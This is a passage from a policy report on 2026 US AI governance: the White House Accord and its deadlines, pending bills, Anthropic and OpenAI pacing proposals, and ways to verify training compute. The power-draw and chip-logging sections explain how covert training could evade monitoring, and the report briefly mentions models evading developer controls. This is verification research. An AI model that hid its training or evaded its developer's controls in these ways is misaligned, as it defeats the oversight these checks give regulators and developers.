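Their worry about concentrated power was reasonable, since the plan's main supporters were frontier developers, who would have had much influence over the standards. But the SEC would at least have supervised the FINRA-style body. The Accord leaves the standards to six large companies with no supervisor, so it does not seem to answer the objection. The accounts of the FINRA-style plan concern testing before release and mention no limit on compute or training pace.

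### The lunch of 29 September

According to a single unnamed source cited in Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026), Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the Accord at a state dinner for China's President Xi Jinping the week before the lunch. He sat beside House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles the major companies could accept, and sent other executives a draft before they met Trump. Huang helped persuade them.

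About two dozen chief executives attended the lunch in the East Room of the White House. Bessent also attended, although his own proposal had made no progress. Six companies signed: Anthropic (Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Huang), OpenAI (its president, Greg Brockman) and xAI, now part of SpaceX (Musk). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among the attendees who did not sign. Their companies had both signed the 2023 White House commitments, and the accounts of the lunch do not explain why they did not sign this time.

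The most detailed account of the private discussion comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Chinese by ifeng's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026). When Amodei raised safety concerns over lunch, Zuckerberg answered that the best way to deal with them was for the whole industry to adopt the principles. A smaller group of executives, White House aides and advisers later settled the details in the Roosevelt Room. There, Huang and others asked Amodei why he publicly described AI's abilities and risks in such extreme terms. He replied that it was important to be honest about the models' abilities and not to play down the dangers.

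By contrast, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called the meeting one of the most constructive and collegial industry gatherings he had ever seen, in a statement quoted in Dagens PS's Swedish report *Techmiljardärerna rök ihop om AI bakom Vita husets stängda dörrar*. Both descriptions may be fair, since executives who disagree about the danger can still agree on a text that lets each company decide how to respond.

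None of these accounts mentions a proposal to limit training. Compute came up indirectly, when Trump told reporters that the companies would help local schools or reduce energy costs to make new data centres more popular. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology's growth. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Amodei, a signatory, said afterwards that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

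### Clayton's task force

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the documents released by then that gave the task force a role in enforcing the Accord.

Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarises the Wall Street Journal's report on the task force's charter. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due on 1 February 2027 if the count began on the day of the announcement. It will examine how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. Officials said the task force would leave most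 risk management to industry. The task force's work can continue beyond 120 days or move to a government agency.

In a CNBC interview on 30 September, Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. He argued that the United States should not back away while other countries press on, and that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. One of his three vice chairs, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, had accused AI companies of "moat-digging". A request for help with a joint slowdown would therefore have gone to a task force with two sceptics among its leaders.

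### The deadlines set on 3 December

The Accord contained no dates. On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of all six companies, and the White House announced deadlines afterwards. CNA (2026) carries Reuters' summary of the statement. The promise about the board has the weakest wording.

| Deadline | Promise | Wording | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | "Agreed" | That the team exists, if the company discloses it |
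| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | "Agreed" | The auditor's name, if the company or auditor discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed" | The announcement and how specific it is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim" | That the committee met, if the company discloses it |

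Companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor may start work without knowing what it will measure the company against. Board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so a committee that meets on time may have little to review beyond plans. The announced deadlines do not include one for an auditor's first report.

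The six companies will write the minimum standards, since neither the Accord nor the summary of the December statement gives that job to an official. It is less clear whether they will all use the same standards. The Accord refers to regular meetings on common standards, but in December the companies promised "internal" standards, which could differ from company to company.

Each company also picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The findings go to a committee of the company's board, and the published terms do not entitle the task force to a copy.

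### The dispute over self-policing

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists what the document lacks, including penalties, a government certification process and a federal agency to supervise compliance. A company that misses a deadline does not break the law. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the hacking incidents the developers had recently disclosed and expected the consequences to grow as models improve.

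Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. His last point is the most damaging to the Accord, because internal controls may catch a misbehaving model but don't change developers' incentive to race.

The mixed record of the 2023 commitments does not inspire much confidence either. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that, shortly before Trump returned to office, only some of the signatories would say explicitly that they still stood by their promises.

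It is also unclear whose interests the text reflects. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September thought it would be good to slow AI development. It also reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. This is a reason to want a supervisor who is independent of both sides, though it does not show that the donation bought anything.

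The Accord's defenders can point to its speed, since companies are due to have auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois starts to require audits of large developers. Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start" that the whole industry could accept. Clayton and Trump would add that it does not put the American lead over China at risk. That is probably true, but mainly because the Accord requires so little that could delay a model. Concern about that lead would be a better argument against a long pause than against a requirement such as publishing an audit report, which need not delay anything.

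The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a fuller case in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It argues that detailed rules written in advance can go out of date or hold back innovation, whereas companies can adapt their own controls as models change, and outside auditors can find faults before anyone gets hurt. If harm still occurs, the audits could help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. The institute also favors letting companies choose their auditors, because this avoids government licensing.

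A company's freedom to choose its auditor is also a weakness, since it can choose a lenient one and replace a strict one. Listed companies also choose their financial auditors, but Congress created a board to inspect those auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The Accord has no similar body to inspect the auditors that AI companies choose.

The Cato Institute looks to the FTC for enforcement, as a law firm had done with the 2023 pledges. The December deadlines help because it is easier to prove that a company hired no auditor than that its controls were not "robust". But the dates come from a White House statement, which a company could try to disown. Ferguson would also have to bring a case against companies whose cooperation his task force depends on.

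The institute's own complaint is that the Accord does not establish when the government may intervene or with what powers. The Commerce Department could still send another letter like the one that took Anthropic's models off the market in June. Developers wanted the FINRA-style body partly to escape that uncertainty.

### What outsiders could check by the end of January

Six companies each made five promises in December, giving outsiders 30 commitments they might want to check. Only six of these, the companies' announcements about internal controls, have to be public under the terms of the promises. Companies will probably disclose some of the others voluntarily, since hiring a reputable auditor is good publicity. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are publicly listed and publish the charters of their main board committees, so a new safety committee, or a new duty for an existing committee, might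 appear there.

Even if all 30 items were public, they would mostly show that teams, contracts and committees exist. To judge whether the controls work, an outsider would need the standards, the auditor's terms of access and at least a summary of the findings. A company could meet every deadline without publishing any of these, and could still start its largest training run yet.

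## Proposals to set training pace by law, August to December 2026

The Accord leaves each company to decide how fast it trains its models. Before and after the signing, members of Congress and some of the same executives proposed public rules that would take part of that decision away from the companies. Two of the proposals would let officials stop a training run, which no known private arrangement allows. By early December, Congress had passed none of them.

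### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Lori Trahan and other co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June and then split among House committees.

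The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, says the law would set one standard, "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and leave the licensed verifiers to compete over how to test for it. The government could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work.

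Test methods could then improve without a new act of Congress. If developers choose their own verifier, the bill would have the same weakness as the Accord, but officials could at least revoke a lenient verifier's licence.

The bill covers companies that train the largest and most capable models. They would have to publish information about each model, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. The requirements would vary with the developer's size, which WLRN describes in terms of revenue and resources.

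Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. This power would cover training, but only in an emergency. The published summaries mention no cap on compute and no limit on the ordinary pace of training, so a developer could keep enlarging its training runs until officials had evidence of imminent danger. Such evidence is hard to get before a model is trained. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

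Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Another part of the original draft would stop states from regulating how developers build models. That ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the package's pieces for a floor vote in December. The elections came first, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They thought it unclear what form AI legislation would take.

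Any bill that has not become law lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors may have to start again. President Trump opposes slowing down and is fairly likely to veto any real limit on training. The new Democratic majorities are too small to override a veto on their own. With every member voting, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

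### The Senate bills

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to give developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and to let the government block the release of unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

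Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In September 2025 they had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. Developers that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

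On 29 September, the day of the Accord, one senator's objection stopped, at least for the moment, a bill to impose mandatory review on AI companies. Six companies promised the same day to review themselves. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that this was the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The Senate can pass a bill at once, without debate or a recorded vote, if no senator objects. An objection does not defeat the bill, but its supporters then need floor time from the majority leader and usually 60 votes to end debate.

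In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. With Democrats in the majority, her plan may matter more in 2027 than the September drafts. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and permanently ban "superintelligence", which their summary defines partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Their ban would limit AI capability regardless of how much compute is used.

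### Anthropic's two proposals

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had also been lobbying in private, pitching a confidential draft bill to lawmakers. Politico had obtained the draft and cited three unnamed people, and Anthropic later confirmed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe as California defines it (over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

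Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would look for such risks and report any they found within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state AI laws. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflected a policy framework the company had been advocating since June, but lawmakers saw the bill's wording before the public knew the bill existed.

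Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive published a more ambitious plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but set out five principles for legislation. By the summary in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A developer assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and discloses serious incidents.
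2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models. The government can block release, internal use or training.
3. Companies must take in the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September.
4. A significantly more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help improve the next one.
5. A model that passes set capability thresholds cannot go through training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

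The October draft covered release and use, while the essay would extend the government's power to training. The two also differ on state law. InfoCom reports that in the essay Amodei wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. Anthropic may have changed its mind in those six weeks, or the draft may have been what it thought Congress would accept.

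The fifth principle comes closest to regulating training pace, because a developer could go only as fast as its safeguards improved. It doesn't cap compute, so a company with good safeguards could train as large a model as it liked. Its effect would depend largely on who judges the safeguards.

The power to block a model would be "subject to a defined administrative process", according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile commentary. Anthropic has reason to want such a process after the Commerce Department's private letter in June. A developer would know beforehand who decides and on what grounds, and a court could check whether officials had followed the steps. But a defined process can still be confidential, as European investigations of AI developers mostly are. To prevent secret decisions, the law would also have to require officials to publish the order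 and their reasons, with redactions where necessary.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can continue. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to end them.

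Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training pushed its next run from November to January at the earliest. In *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Amodei says that no safety incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its safeguards are not good enough by January. He says the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Over 100 more employees are moving to safety and security teams, and Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

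These steps affect training pace more directly than anything in the Accord, but the evidence for them is Anthropic's own account. Customers can see whether Anthropic releases a model, but only insiders or embedded evaluators could tell whether a researcher had used a new model on day ten.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Supporters of legislation usually argue that a developer that slows down voluntarily loses ground to rivals that don't. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote, as quoted in an Axios article carried by Ya Libnan.

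### How much a waiting period slows the next model

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor with less and less human involvement. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

During the wait, however, researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose that a developer produces a new model every 180 days if its staff can use the latest one as soon as training ends. With the previous model they work at a fraction *r* of that speed. A wait of *w* days therefore costs them (1 − *r*) × *w* days of work, which they have to make up later:

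new interval = old interval + (1 − *r*) × *w*

If the previous model lets them work at 80% of full speed, a 60-day wait lengthens the interval by 12 days, to 192. A 14-day wait lengthens it by about three days.

The formula works as long as the wait ends before the next model is ready. If AI speeds up research so much that a new model takes only 30 days, two models may be waiting at once, and staff must use one that is two generations old. The table assumes that each generation further back slows staff by the same proportion, and that the developer does not add chips or staff.

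| Wait | 180-day interval, previous model 80% as fast | 180-day interval, 50% as fast | 30-day interval, 80% as fast | 30-day interval, 50% as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 183 days | 187 days | 33 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 192 days | 210 days | 41 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 198 days | 225 days | 46 days | 70 days |

If the previous model is 80% as fast as the new one, a 60-day wait lengthens the slow cycle by 7% and the fast one by more than a third. The control-rod comparison is therefore reasonable, because the rule would do little now and more if progress accelerated out of control. The figures are probably a little high, because part of each cycle is the training run, whose length depends on chips and not on which model the staff use.

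For now the 50% column is close to an upper limit. METR, which has been assessing Anthropic since October, found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Working at half speed would therefore be roughly like having no AI help.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. As in the simple example, the delay was limited because research continues with a model that is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two". The wait alone would not come close to that, but the thresholds in his fifth principle might, since they could delay a model for as long as its safeguards were inadequate.

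In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, harshly criticizes the 14-day wait. He supposes that it would take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of runaway self-improvement to the dangerous level. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the six waits would add only 84 days.

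A company could also weaken the rule by making many small improvements, none big enough to count as "significantly more capable". Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait, but the agency would first have to know that a new model existed.

### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

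The post gives no figure for any threshold, names no one to enforce the limits, and assigns the government no role. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The proposal would limit capability, so it would limit training pace only indirectly. As a shared standard among rivals, it would also raise the same antitrust questions as the September essay.

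OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other tests, and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the correct tokens in a four-token text. The product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8, the same as if each token had been picked at random from about 2.8 equally likely tokens.

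Perplexity scores from different developers are hard to compare because developers split text into tokens differently. Two models can give the same page the same overall probability but have different perplexities. If one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, another that splits it into 750 longer tokens has a perplexity of 8^(1000/750), or 16, because it makes fewer but harder predictions. The second model looks half as good, although it predicted the page equally well. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem.

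A model gets a better perplexity score on text that resembles its training data, and a much better one on text it has memorised, so the developers would need to share a test text that none of them had trained on. Post-training can make a model more useful while making it worse at predicting ordinary text. The score also leaves out what a model gains from using tools or from reasoning at length before it answers.

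Perplexity also does not show how a model compares with people. For years, language models have been better than people at predicting the next token, including models that were plainly less intelligent in most other ways. OpenAI would need another test to decide when a model had become too smart relative to humans.

OpenAI has begun to publish its perplexity figures over time, though it calls them competitively sensitive. This is useful, and more than its rivals had offered, but outsiders cannot check the figures without the test text and the probabilities that the unreleased models produce.

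### Sacks's objection about fixed costs

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs selling a single family of models, and that small companies adapting models for business customers could not afford those costs.

Compliance costs that do not grow with a company take up a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. If assessments, audits and evaluators cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and one with $100 million would spend 20%.

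The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Amodei would cover only companies at or near the frontier, the FRONTIER Act varies its requirements with the size of the developer, and the state laws reserve most duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Such exemptions would spare most of the firms Sacks describes, as long as the law is clear about who is responsible for a customised model. Otherwise, a small firm that fine-tuned a frontier model might legally count as a frontier developer.

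If the exemption has a single revenue threshold, a company just above it takes on the whole cost at once, so several tiers are better than one. Axios also points out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. An exemption based only on size reduces the burden on small firms but leaves some dangerous models uncovered.

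Sacks also complained about delay. In August, in remarks carried by Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called the FINRA-style plan a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. The warning is fair for any law that requires approval of every model. It applies less to the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's October draft, which would let officials step in only when danger was imminent. Amodei's essay falls in between, because mandatory testing could create a queue if there were too few qualified testers.

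Exemptions do not address the concern that large companies will help write the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length but never mentioned controlling the officials who could switch it off. Hot Air suggests, mostly by insinuation, that the evaluators would come from organisations with ties to Anthropic. A law could address the underlying conflict of interest by barring evaluators with a financial interest in the company, as Illinois does for its auditors.

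The table compares the main proposals, with Anthropic's voluntary rule for contrast.

| Proposal | Who decides | What is limited | What is published | How to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary; licensed verifiers assess developers | Development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Information about each model | Probably in federal court, as with most final agency decisions |
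| Anthropic's October draft | The government, after reports from registered evaluators | Release or use, if an imminent risk meets the damage or casualty test | Unclear; evaluators report imminent risks to Commerce | Probably in federal court |
| Amodei's November principles | Government agencies, with licensed testers | Training, internal use and release; a 60- to 90-day wait before a model helps build its successor | Serious incidents; sensitive details go to evaluators or regulators | A "defined administrative process", then probably the courts |
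| OpenAI's November limits | Nobody named | Capability relative to people, by thresholds without figures | OpenAI's own perplexity scores | No procedure proposed |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Anthropic | Use of a new model to make later ones more capable | The rule itself | None; Anthropic can change it |

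## How compute reports and training limits could be checked

A limit on training is hard to enforce if officials must rely on the developer's own account of how much it trained. The problem is worse between countries, because each government will suspect the other of cheating. The simplest checks use sales records and electricity readings. The most ambitious would have the chips themselves record training.

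### What a report would contain

None of the laws now in force makes a developer publish its training compute. A report that someone else could check would need at least:

- the total number of operations, and how the developer counted them;
- the model's parameters and training tokens;
- the number, type and location of the chips;
- the start and end dates, the speed the chips reached and any long interruptions;
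- the compute spent on post-training and on generating training data;
- any large runs planned for the coming months.

An outsider can check these figures against each other because they give two estimates of total compute. One applies the usual formula to the parameters and tokens, and the other uses the number of chips, their speed and the running time. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two estimates differ by about a seventh. Interruptions during training could easily explain a gap of that size, but not a threefold gap.

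To understate the compute used in a training run, a developer would have to alter several figures consistently, and chipmakers, cloud companies and power suppliers have their own records of some of those figures. But a consistent report could still leave out a whole run.

The dates let readers follow the pace of training. A compute total for each model shows how large the runs were, but not how soon one followed another.

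### What 100,000 chips can do in 90 days

Suppose officials know only that a site has 100,000 chips, each managing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days the site can perform

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This is three times the threshold in the American state laws, so the developer could have used the site to train a model that they cover. But it may have used the chips to answer users' questions during the 90 days instead. A single reported run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would account for about a quarter of the site's capacity. The rest may have gone to serving users, small experiments or a second, undeclared run.

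The ceiling also depends on the assumed speed. Chips calculate faster when they use less precise numbers, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses an optimistic assumption equivalent to about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second for an H100. At that speed, the site could perform 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer can also spread one run over several sites.

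Small sites are easier to rule out because a developer with 1,000 chips at the original speed would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### Chip sales and registers

To calculate any of this, officials need to know who has the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the main factories in the chip supply chain register with a central verifier. This is practical because there are so few such factories. According to the draft agreement, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors.

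A register of sales shows how many chips each buyer should have, but not what the buyer does with them. It also misses smuggled chips and many of those sold before it began.

Export licences are a poor substitute because they record how many chips a company may buy, not how many it receives. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Washington allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. At the speed used above, 75,000 chips could perform 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. But by July a US trade official said that very few of the chips had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

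### Cloud customer records

A cloud company records which customer rented which chips and for how long so that it can bill them. It can use the chip-hours to calculate the most training compute the customer could have used on those chips. Executive Order 14110 relied on this when it directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report on foreign customers.

The records show less about the largest developers, which run many of their own chips. A customer that rents from several companies may also look small to each of them, so somebody would have to combine the records. Even then, the bills would not normally show whether the chips were used for training or other heavy computing.

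### Electricity

Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, so the site in the example would draw about 140 megawatts. A building that uses this much power is hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes estimates of the power and computing capacity of the largest AI data centres, based partly on satellite images and permits. The estimates cover only what a site could do, and they depend on guessing the type of chip correctly, since newer chips perform more operations per watt.

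Smaller data centres are harder to detect. According to the draft agreement, those with 100,000 chips are easy to find, those with 10,000 probably are too, those with 1,000 may or may not be, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking at suppliers' records as well, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. It also proposes checking the design of declared data centres, as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear facilities, to make sure they have no hidden rooms.

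Closer measurements can help show what the chips are doing, because training and answering queries draw current in different patterns. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable. A detector built only from recordings of permitted work (idling and answering queries) flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training, even when the experiment disguised the training in five ways. The method fails if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work, because the detector then treats training as normal and can miss it without any sign of a fault.

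A month earlier, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined how much hidden computation a power record could not rule out if the operator tried to fool it. In the worst case on Nvidia's older A100 chips, this was 116% of the declared machine's capacity, so the record excluded nothing useful. A schedule designed to match the declared energy use could hide at least 41%. Under the tightest restrictions, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

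If those percentages held for the site in the example, 41% would be about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train a hidden model above the American state threshold. The 5.9% would be about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, under the state threshold but still above the EU's. Power readings with reruns might therefore be enough to check a limit of 10^26 FLOP at a site this size, but not one of 10^24.

The two studies are compatible. It is easier to recognise that a chip is training than to put an upper limit on how much training it could have done, and training could be disguised in ways other than the five tested.

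### Workload logs

An operator can keep a log of every job its chips run, and inspectors can rerun a sample of those jobs to see whether the results match. This lets inspectors check what power readings can't show, but only for work the operator has declared.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to find work missing from the log. A gateway would compute and timestamp a hash of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original data. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs corresponded to that traffic. The gateway is still a schematic design, and it would not address undeclared data centres or establish whether the declared jobs were allowed.

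### Records made by the chips

The best-known early scheme comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, written at Harvard. It would work like this:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software freezes the chip briefly and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It stores a hash of the copy where the owner cannot change it.
2. The developer keeps the copy and a transcript of the training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
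3. Inspectors choose chips at random and examine them on site or at a neutral place. They check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies a matching transcript. The two sides then check that this training would have produced those weights, using a procedure meant to keep the data and the model secret.
5. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

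The inspectors need only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If a run uses a share *q* of the chips, and each chip saves *f* copies a day on average, then the number of chips to inspect after *t* days, for a probability *p* of catching the run, is

chips = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q* × (1 − e^(−*ft*)))

This is Shavit's formula for a run no longer than one inspection period. Suppose a tenth of the 100,000 chips take part for 30 days, and each saves a copy every ten days on average. About 95% of the participating chips will then hold some evidence. If inspectors examine 24 chips, they have a 90% chance of finding at least one that holds evidence. If only 1% of the chips take part, they have to examine 242 for the same chance.

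Copies saved early in a training run can't show that a developer broke the limit, because it might have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit. He estimated that catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

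Shavit presented the scheme as a set of open problems, and several are serious. The software cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Rerunning a whole training run to check a transcript would take as much computing as the original, and the result would probably differ slightly. The scheme did not cover hundreds of thousands of chips already in use in 2023, many of which lacked the necessary security features.

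Another approach uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even its owner cannot read or alter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that a chip with this feature could prove to a regulator that total training compute had stayed below a threshold, without revealing the model or the data. But it reports that current versions for AI chips do not work across several chips at once, and a frontier run needs thousands. The draft agreement, citing earlier research, estimates that it will take two to five years to develop chip-based controls that could withstand a competent government.

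The methods also differ in how soon anyone could use them and how much they would reveal about a developer's business.

| Evidence | Readiness | Commercial information at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and registers | Sales records exist, but a global register does not | Expansion plans and suppliers |
| Cloud customer records | Available now, if a law requires them | Customers, spending and the timing of projects |
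| Satellite images and site power | Usable now for large sites | Little from images; metered power shows how busy a site is |
| Current measured at the chip | Early experiments | When a developer is training |
| Workload logs and reruns | Logs are common, but secure reruns need more work | Code, data and models, unless inspectors work under strict controls |
| Records made by the chips | Research designs | Only hashes if the system works, but possibly weights if it fails |

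### Inspections under the draft agreement of 2025

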